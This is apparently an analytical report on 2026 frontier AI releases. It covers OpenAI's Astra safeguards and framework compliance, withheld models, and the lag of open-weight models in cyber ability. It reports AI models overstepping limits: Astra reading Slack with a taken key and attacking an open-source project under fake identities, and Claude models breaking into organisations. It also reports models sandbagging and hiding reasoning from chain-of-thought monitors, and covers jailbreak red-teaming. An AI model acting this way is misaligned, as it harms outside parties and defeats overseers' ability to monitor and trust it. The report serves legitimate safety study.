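Several safeguards keep the public version within these limits. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse prohibited requests. Without other safeguards, it refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to trick models into complying, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison favors Astra because the attackers designed the requests to defeat earlier models. Misuse classifiers then check what gets past the model's refusals. Some look for patterns in the model's internal activity that suggest it is about to write something harmful. If they find one, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check is complete. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version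 that refuses a wider range of requests.

Four outside companies tried to get around these safeguards. Unlike ordinary customers, they could see which layer had blocked each request, but none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who had more information, including the model's private reasoning, found new ways to get help with exploits. OpenAI was still testing the defences it had added against these methods. It expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them hard to find.

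OpenAI controls access to Daybreak Blue through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals verify their identity. Anyone who does not also turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security stays on the standard version. This requirement helps protect approved defenders' accounts from being stolen by attackers. OpenAI also restricts access for high-risk organisations and countries, and keeps monitoring approved users.

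OpenAI first gave a small group of "alpha testers" advanced cyber access to Astra and planned to add defenders later through Daybreak Blue. It also makes models specifically for security work. It launched GPT-5.6-Cyber before Astra and GPT-6 Cyber afterwards, in November.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through a company's own software will stop.

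### Watching for actions nobody requested

Misuse classifiers help less when the model oversteps its instructions while working for an honest user, so OpenAI added a second AI system for these cases. It reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works, and can pause or end a conversation if it detects signs of a serious problem. It runs alongside Astra without approving each step, so Astra can do damage before the system reacts. For some requests from other companies' software, the system can send an alert but cannot stop the task or connect it to earlier ones.

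OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour by replaying 54,218 of its staff's programming tasks in a simulation. The monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Astra's rate was only 0.063%, but at that rate a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

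The monitor may also be less reliable with Astra than with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra reveals less about its misbehaviour in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitoring when testers instruct it to. In one test, OpenAI told models to answer questions badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that could read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In a different test, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every successful attack on a forbidden target.

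Testers had to ask for most of this evasion, so it is evidence of what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. But it also matters for capability tests, because OpenAI might place a future model that underperformed on purpose below a threshold it had crossed. OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably catch a model doing this secretly.

### The UK test of unrequested attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of a hacking exercise. It designed the test after models under evaluation had attacked real open-source projects. AISI described one such incident in August as "possible, sustained, and new" behaviour.

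The test gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra could try a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software the target depends on instead of attacking the target directly. Other AI models simulated everything Astra's tools could reach, so Astra could not harm a real system.

OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra attacked an outside open-source project without being asked to in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for the project, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made useful contributions first to gain their trust. When the institute made the ban on internet access more explicit, the count fell to 2 of 500 runs.

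These attacks cast doubt on OpenAI's claim that Astra was its best-behaved model. OpenAI had run a similar test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that placed a tempting target outside the assigned task. Sol tried to attack the target in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of mistake OpenAI already knew about without learning to respect limits in general. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and to stress that a model with no failures in a test is not necessarily reliable elsewhere.

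Astra may also have realised that the institute's environment was fake. In its chain of thought, it often raised this possibility and sometimes identified real mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the systems are simulated, the danger is smaller than the 12% rate suggests. But models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that it is in a test offers limited protection.

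The institute's figures therefore show that Astra could attack people outside its task and, under some conditions, tended to do so, but they don't show how often a customer's copy would. The institute chose a situation likely to cause trouble, and it may also have tested Astra without a safeguard that customers' copies have. OpenAI explained that in an earlier exercise with Sol, the institute switched off the misuse classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability. Finding out how many attacks the safeguards would stop would require running the same test with them working.

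Telling Astra plainly that the internet was off limits reduced the attack rate from 12% to 0.4%, which suggests that companies giving it security work can prevent most attacks with clear instructions. At the lower rate, a company running a thousand such tasks would still expect about four attacks.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

OpenAI met the framework's general conditions for release, but its compliance with the special rules for Critical models is less clear.

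| What the April 2025 framework provides | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|
| A Critical model needs safeguards during development | It tightened isolation and monitoring in August, and paused work that fell short |
| Development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | It paused some training, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted the largest run on 28 August |
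| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | On 18 August it was still promising to update it |
| Leadership decides on release after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The group made a recommendation, and leadership judged the safeguards sufficient |

The second row is the hardest to assess, because OpenAI could argue that *Path to Astra* contains the missing Critical standard. It says the safeguards for Critical models must robustly prevent criminals from using the model's most dangerous abilities, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These aims are broad and have no pass mark, so an outsider cannot use them to work out which test result would have prevented Astra's release. OpenAI also published them only two days before the release.

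OpenAI can also argue that the duty to halt applied only once it had decided that Astra was Critical, by which time most of the new safeguards were in place. One clause of the framework can fairly be read that way, but elsewhere the framework requires extra safeguards and "extreme caution" as soon as OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical. The company had seen that possibility by 7 August, and its pauses that month look like an attempt to meet this requirement, though they were not a complete halt.

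The missing update is a clearer departure from the framework, although the framework described it only as an expectation. The September system card uses the same definition of Critical as the April 2025 framework, so OpenAI seems to have reached that level before revising the rules for it.

The first version of the framework, OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had stricter written rules. The company could release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. These rules could still have allowed Astra's release if safeguards lowered its score enough, but OpenAI would have had to claim openly that they reduced the danger by two levels, from critical to medium. Since 2025, it has had to find only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

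### For and against the release

Supporters of the release can argue that a capability threshold should trigger safeguards, not a ban. The Critical rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, and most customers don't get that access. By OpenAI's figures, someone with the public version will rarely get a working exploit, while a verified defender usually will. Withholding the whole model would also have denied it to people who wanted help with accounting or chemistry. If the safeguards fail, OpenAI can tighten them or withdraw the model, because it hosts Astra itself.

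The threshold also changed what OpenAI did. The company stopped work it would otherwise have continued, accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research, and used more computing power for monitoring. Some of this was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but the rules OpenAI applied to Astra on 7 August came directly from the Critical warning. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its behaviour in safety tests.

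Critics can reply that a limit means little if the company it binds also decides what crossing it requires. In December 2025 Axios described Critical as the level at which models become unsafe. Nine months later OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached that level and started selling the model the same week. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards and published only a summary of its internal safeguards report. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the 2023 version, had warned that the policy depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit.

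A developer usually learns that a model is Critical after paying for most of its training, when competitors are close behind and customers are waiting. If the company hasn't yet written its standard for adequate safeguards, it has a strong incentive to set one that its current safeguards can meet. OpenAI's documents don't show that it did this with Astra, but they would look much the same if it had.

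The case for the release is reasonably good on misuse. Several independent layers of safeguards protect the public version, and outside testers with unusual access failed to defeat them. The case is weaker on the risk that Astra will do things nobody requested. OpenAI had less ability to monitor Astra's reasoning than Sol's, and the UK institute had found unrequested attacks before the launch. Apollo Research, another outside tester, saw Astra mention that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and warned that its good behaviour in those tests was not substantial evidence either way. Keeping Astra inside the company would not have removed this danger, but a wide release means far more tasks in which it could go wrong.

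The critics are right about the threshold itself. A rule that allows release once safeguards are sufficient can still constrain a company if outsiders know beforehand what "sufficient" means. For the next Critical model, OpenAI could publish the required results in advance, such as the maximum success rate for outside jailbreakers and the maximum rate of unrequested attacks with every safeguard on. The framework revision it promised in August would be the obvious place.

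## Models held back in autumn 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all held back AI models or delayed work on them in autumn 2026, for different reasons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its instructions. Anthropic paused general releases because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and separately postponed training its next model. It was also heavily using a model it did not plan to release. Keeping a model inside the company makes it much harder for criminals to use, but does little to stop the model from causing harm while staff test or use it.

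### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, a month after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

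Better misuse classifiers would not have solved this problem, because a model can overstep its instructions even when the request is harmless. Withholding the model reduces the number of tasks in which this can happen.

OpenAI seems to have been stricter with GPT-6.1 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra, which it released despite the unrequested attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's test. It may have found worse behaviour in the newer model or become less willing to accept such behaviour.

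Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave access only to selected users, according to Business Today. Companies sometimes restrict early access because they are short of computing power or want to fix faults before more customers arrive, so a limited launch alone does not show that a developer considers a model dangerous.

Google released at least some of its Gemini 4 models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article attacking Anthropic, counts four released between mid-October and 18 November. If that count is right, Google was releasing a new model almost every week while Anthropic was delaying its next one.

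### Anthropic's Model 2

In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had developed two successors to Claude Mythos 5, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 was the more capable, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but staff used it heavily for programming and generating data. They saw a noticeable improvement on many tasks, though it was smaller than the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

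In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and never intends to release. It attributed the higher risk estimate to recent cybersecurity incidents. Without these explanations, the two announcements could suggest that Anthropic considered Model 2 too dangerous to sell.

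Model 2 is therefore not a clear case of withholding for safety, though it does show that a company can rely on a model stronger than any it sells. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

### Three delays at Anthropic

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes several delays. Amodei still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thought developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. He also proposed laws based on the same principles.

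The essay covers three delays and one new rule for research. The first two delays affect models Anthropic has already trained. The third affects pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data.

| What Anthropic delayed or limited | Models affected | Anthropic's reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | New frontier models, not named | Its misuse classifiers fell short of what more capable models need | When the classifiers have improved |
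| Full internal deployment | One frontier model, not named | It wanted to continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No date given |
| The start of pretraining | The next model | It wanted to protect the weights better and improve alignment | January 2027, or later if progress is too slow |
| Use in research on more capable models | Each new model that advances the frontier | People need time to study a model before it helps build the next one | 14 days after training |

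Some reports treated these measures as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) accurately quotes Amodei's passage on the first two delays, but opens by saying that Anthropic had postponed a model's release to gain six more weeks for safeguards. The six weeks apply to pretraining. A reader could wrongly conclude that a finished model would go on sale in January, when Anthropic had said only that it might start training one then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the release pause from the training delay.

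Delaying the start of pretraining differs from withholding in the usual sense because no finished model exists yet. It also postpones the dangers of having one, including theft of the weights. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

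Anthropic made other changes at the same time. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and was moving over 100 more. It had begun to require that its most sensitive models be trained and run on tightly restricted computer clusters, and it was reviewing the data and practice tasks it trains models on. Smaller research projects continued.

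Anthropic had already disclosed the pretraining delay on 26 October in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in the prospectus that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft.

On 9 November, between the prospectus and the essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic offers Mythos models only to approved users, so a pause in general releases would have applied only to Fable 5.2. Amodei wrote that the pause was recent but gave no starting date in the passage Johnson quotes. It may have begun after 9 November, or Anthropic may have thought its classifiers were adequate for Fable 5.2 but not for a stronger model. The second explanation fits his wording better, since he said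 the classifiers fell short of the standard that "more capable models" require.

In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public because it trusted its classifiers to block the most dangerous requests. By November it no longer trusted them to do this for its newest models. A developer that relies on classifiers has to improve them as its models improve, or they will protect the public less well with each release.

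### The share price and Anthropic's motives

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of 30 November, according to Tech Trenches. The company had listed on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion. Its value reached $2 trillion that day and then fell to about $1.3 trillion, so a 7% rise was worth roughly $90 billion. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that six days before the essay, the shares fell below their initial price for the first time in premarket trading.

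The blog Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a risk before the listing and to the public as safety leadership afterwards. It also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

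The rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, but it is poor evidence that they welcomed it. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Amodei's essay also contained commercial news: he wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own as a security measure, and that Claude had sped up this work. Mynavi News reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day.

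The share price can't show why Anthropic delayed the training either. The company made that decision by 26 October, more than three weeks before its shares began trading, and could not have known how the market would react on 30 November. It could choose when to publish the essay, and a company whose shares have just fallen has an obvious reason to want good publicity. But Anthropic could benefit from the publicity and still have delayed the training for safety reasons.

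What Anthropic gives up is better evidence of its motives. If its account is accurate, losing six weeks to close competitors and moving more than a hundred people to other work are real sacrifices. The company warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has no real choice.

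### Employees' fears about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on accounts from more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. They said that the models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

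Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep the strongest future models for internal use. In one version, customers would get products for particular fields, such as science or business, without direct access to those models.

The unnamed sources had good reason to avoid speaking openly about their employers, but their anonymity makes their claims hard to weigh. The article doesn't show how common each view was, or which models and tests the sources meant. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said the public should hear directly from the employees. Lawmakers could ask for those details if the employees testified.

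OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra partly support the claim about hidden reasoning, because a monitor that read only the model's chain of thought missed most of the cases where the model failed on purpose. But OpenAI had told the model to hide these failures, and Mills' sources mentioned no such instruction when they described models misleading their monitors.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for how it trained and used its models. Incidents in the previous months support this.

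### What keeping a model internal prevents

If the main worry is that customers will misuse or distil a model, keeping it internal works as long as access stays secure. Mistakes in the misuse classifiers also matter less, because far fewer people can exploit them.

A model can attack outsiders during testing, and withholding it from customers does not prevent this. Anthropic disclosed in July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, that Claude models had broken into three organisations. KTVU reported that Google's Gemini got into three companies during a test in May, by guessing passwords in one case and finding login details in a public repository in the other two. Meta's Muse hacked another company when a misconfigured test, run by the security company Irregular, gave it internet access.

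Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other problems that occurred in tests and in the company's everyday use of Claude. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link shorteners to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic reported that the cases had minimal effect and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It informed the White House and each agency involved.

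"Internal" use can also include many people who are not employees, such as the contractors Anthropic pays to rate its models' answers. In its August risk report, Anthropic described a serious failure on the platforms these contractors used, which the Russian technology site iXBT details in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for Anthropic's staff switched off both the biological weapons classifiers and the logging of their results. About 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations on the affected platforms.

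Several contractors also obtained an access key for models that included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview ran without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the conversations, and it flagged 1,197, or about nine in every million. More than half of these came from Anthropic's own teams. The company found no clear malicious use, but people read only 62 of the flagged conversations closely, so this conclusion depends heavily on Sonnet 5's search. Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made it more likely that other, unknown problems existed.

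An unreleased model can also be stolen, because its weights are on the company's computers as soon as training produces them. Restricted clusters and better protection of the weights reduce this risk. Withholding the model from customers reduces it only by closing off one way into the company's systems.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of a model than through customers' use. This is plausible because a model used internally may work on the company's code, security systems and future models, which a model used by customers usually can't reach. The comparison does not cover deliberate misuse, which becomes more likely when more people have access.

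An internal model can also speed up the development of stronger ones. The 14-day rule limits this slightly by keeping a new model out of research on more capable successors for two weeks, although staff can still use it for safety and security work. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. For example, a project that teaches a model to find its own programming mistakes could make it both safer and more capable. Two weeks is also a short time to find a problem that a model may be hiding.

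### Outside checks on internal models

Outsiders learn less about a model that stays inside a company. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months, so it may use an unreleased model for months before the public reads about it. Independent researchers also can't test Anthropic's claims by using the model themselves.

For the August risk report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to judge whether the report was honest. According to iXBT, the model's review found the report mostly candid, but said one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and objected that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it. The disclosure is useful, but a review by one of the company's own models is not independent, especially in a report on whether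 those models can be trusted.

Outside human evaluators can provide a better check. Anthropic has brought in people from the research group METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and promised them access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but writes that developers have not given evaluators all the promised access, partly to protect their intellectual property. To assess the risks of internal use, evaluators need to see how staff use a model, what it can access and which alarms it has set off.

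This affects the choice that Mills' sources were debating. Keeping the strongest models internal makes sense if the main danger is misuse by criminals, but people who fear losing control of a model have a stronger case for delaying its training or limiting what staff can do with it. Anthropic did both, and delaying full internal deployment while it strengthened its controls addressed the second danger more directly than pausing releases to customers.

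## How much time withholding buys

Withholding a dangerous model gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. For Claude Mythos Preview, the length of that head start depends on which ability one measures and whether a rival's hosted model counts as available to attackers, since they would still have to get past that model's safeguards.

| Ability | Another model that showed it | Time since the announcement on 7 April 2026 |
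|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network | GPT-5.5, a hosted model, in 3 of 10 attempts | 16 days |
| Completing The Last Ones | Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in 1 of 10 attempts | 111 days |
| Writing exploits for known Firefox flaws | GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, for six versions of the browser | 218 days at most |
| Taking full control through the browser flaws in ExploitBench | No open-weight model by late July | More than 111 days |

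### Rival companies

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. It succeeded three times in AISI's test, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, although a newer version succeeded six times. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives* suggests that several companies' best models may be reaching similar abilities at about the same time. By the summer, four publicly released hosted models had completed the range, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

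Sixteen days is the shortest reasonable estimate of the head start. A rival model's test score does not mean attackers can use the ability, because the public version has safeguards. GPT-5.5 was also weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, the ability that worried Anthropic most. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* quotes a social media post that gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5.

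### Open-weight models

Attackers who can't get past a hosted model's safeguards can wait for an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long they would have to wait. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and also ran the models on its cyber ranges. It then looked for older hosted models with similar results.

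| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable hosted model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised these results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The summary leaves out DeepSeek's poor result on The Last Ones, so it is more accurate for the best open-weight model than for both models. AISI also had only a few cyber ranges to test on, and could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. It did not tune its tools to the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities.

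The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts can partly make up for a weaker model. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. On a monitored network, though, each failed attempt also gives defenders a chance to notice the attack.

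AISI measured these lags against hosted models from before April, so they don't show when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the recent jump in ability as quickly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, but well below the strongest American models.

Kimi K3 is a better test. Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts but never gained full control in ExploitBench. Less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone with enough hardware could sometimes repeat one of that model's best-known results, but Anthropic's main reason for withholding it still applied.

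Later estimates do not show the lag continuing to shrink. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many cybersecurity tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the scores the best hosted models had on this index six to seven months earlier. On its index of general ability, Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind in hacking than in other work, though the two figures were calculated differently.

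On some attacks, the difference between restricted and public models is already small. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, built two simulated networks and compared DeepSeek with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a model OpenAI offers only to approved users. According to Mediafax, citing WIRED, the restricted model completed about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek 73%. In the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, the restricted model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

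Meanwhile, the leading hosted models have moved ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder cyber range with stronger security and no planted way in. Both models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a typical cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The result does not mean that either model could break into any well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, one important Windows defence was off, and a mistake in a router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

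OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them could match it between January and April 2027. This is only a projection, but anyone relying on a head start over open-weight models can check it.

### Small models that are shown the right code

Some researchers argued that attackers did not need Mythos Preview because small open-weight models could find the same flaws when shown the relevant code. The small models' success is good evidence that understanding a flaw often takes less ability than Anthropic's announcement might suggest. It also partly supports Schneier's claim that other models were as good as Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities.

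But the test leaves out the search for the flaw. Anthropic needed about a thousand runs to find the old OpenBSD flaw because it didn't know where to look. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or separate blocks of code, and only one contains a serious flaw. A small model that always recognises the flaw but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless functions would produce about 500 false alarms, which would take an expert about 12 weeks to check at an hour each. In a fair comparison, the small model would have to search the whole program and write an exploit. Testers would count its false alarms and check whether it still reported the flaw after someone had fixed it.

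Open-source projects often publish the fix for a flaw before users receive the update, so attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw instead of searching for it themselves. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 is not a small model, but anyone can download it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this was a controlled test and that the browser has more than 200 million users.

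Publishing a fix can use up part of the head start that withholding a model gives defenders. If a project publishes a fix two weeks before the update reaches users, attackers with a model like GLM-5.3 have those two weeks to write an exploit. Projects can reduce this risk by releasing updates sooner or by keeping security fixes private until the update is ready.

### Release as a game between attackers and defenders

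*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to calculate how long defenders should have a new model before the developer releases it to everyone else. The players are a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and chooses *W*, the number of weeks for which only the defender has the model. If *W* is zero, the defender and attacker get it at the same time. The developer can also withhold the model from both for the whole game.

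The defender and the attacker then play 48 weekly rounds, each taking one action per round. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker can find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Shipping always works, but every other step succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model.

Once the attacker has an exploit, the damage it does is proportional to the share of users who have not installed the patch. That share falls by about 11 percentage points a week after the patch ships, reaching zero after nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues based this rate on an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw.

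The attacker tries to do as much damage as possible, and the defender tries to prevent it. If the developer delays release by *W* weeks, its payoff is *U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *cW*. Here *u* is the defender's welfare, which falls with damage and with the defender's effort, and *c* is the developer's loss from each week of delay.

No one has measured the probabilities of success, so Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate the probabilities from published tests. For example, the simulated experts' average estimate of the chance of writing a working exploit in any one week was 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so these estimates give the following times for a single flaw.

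| Who has Mythos Preview (the others have Opus 4.6) | Average time until the defender ships a patch | Average time until the attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

If both sides have the newer model, both work faster, but the attacker's average lead grows from about 1.5 weeks to 3. If only the defender has it, the patch ships about 1.5 weeks before the exploit is ready. These averages leave out both the weeks users take to install a patch and attacks that work backwards from one.

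In the full game, which includes both flaws, the developer's best choice for Mythos Preview was a 24-week window. Compared with immediate public release, this reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27.

Landolt and colleagues then varied the panel's estimates at random, 150 times for each of four steps from one model to the next. Early access for the defender was the best choice in 80% of draws for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and in 95% for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The draws varied only the models' abilities, so these figures are not the probability that early access is right in the real world. The researchers fixed the penalty for delay at a value chosen from the range in which a limited window was best in a trial version of the game. Early access for Mythos Preview remained the best choice at every penalty they examined, but nobody knows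 how harmful delay is in reality. The five experts were also all the same AI system playing different roles, so their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty.

The length of the window is even less certain. It falls from 24 weeks to 12 if the game has one flaw instead of two, while Anthropic's scans found thousands of flaws. Landolt and colleagues say their model identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

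The game also assumes that the attacker stays one generation behind until the developer releases the model. GPT-5.5 appeared 16 days into what would have been a 168-day window, and outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day. If attackers could use either model's cyber abilities, most of the window would have given defenders no advantage. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work.

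The game also has no misuse classifiers, so a public release gives the attacker everything the defender gets. The result therefore favours early access over a release without classifiers. It can't show whether early access is better than a general release with classifiers, which Anthropic chose for Fable 5.

The game also does not represent the many separate defenders in a real programme, most of whom have no early access. A 24-week window for Mythos Preview would have ended on 22 September, when most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch.

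The basic argument still holds despite these objections. Shipping a safe patch takes more steps than writing an exploit, so giving both sides the same faster tool can help the attacker more. Some evidence also suggests that firms use early access productively. The post quoted by Mediafax describes a study of 13 firms that had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The number of flaws they disclosed rose by about 120% relative to 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join, but by only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China. The smaller figure is probably closer to the model's real effect, because the large firms outside China are more similar to the 13 partners. But Anthropic chose the partners, and the study counted disclosed flaws, not patches.

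### Which actors withholding delays

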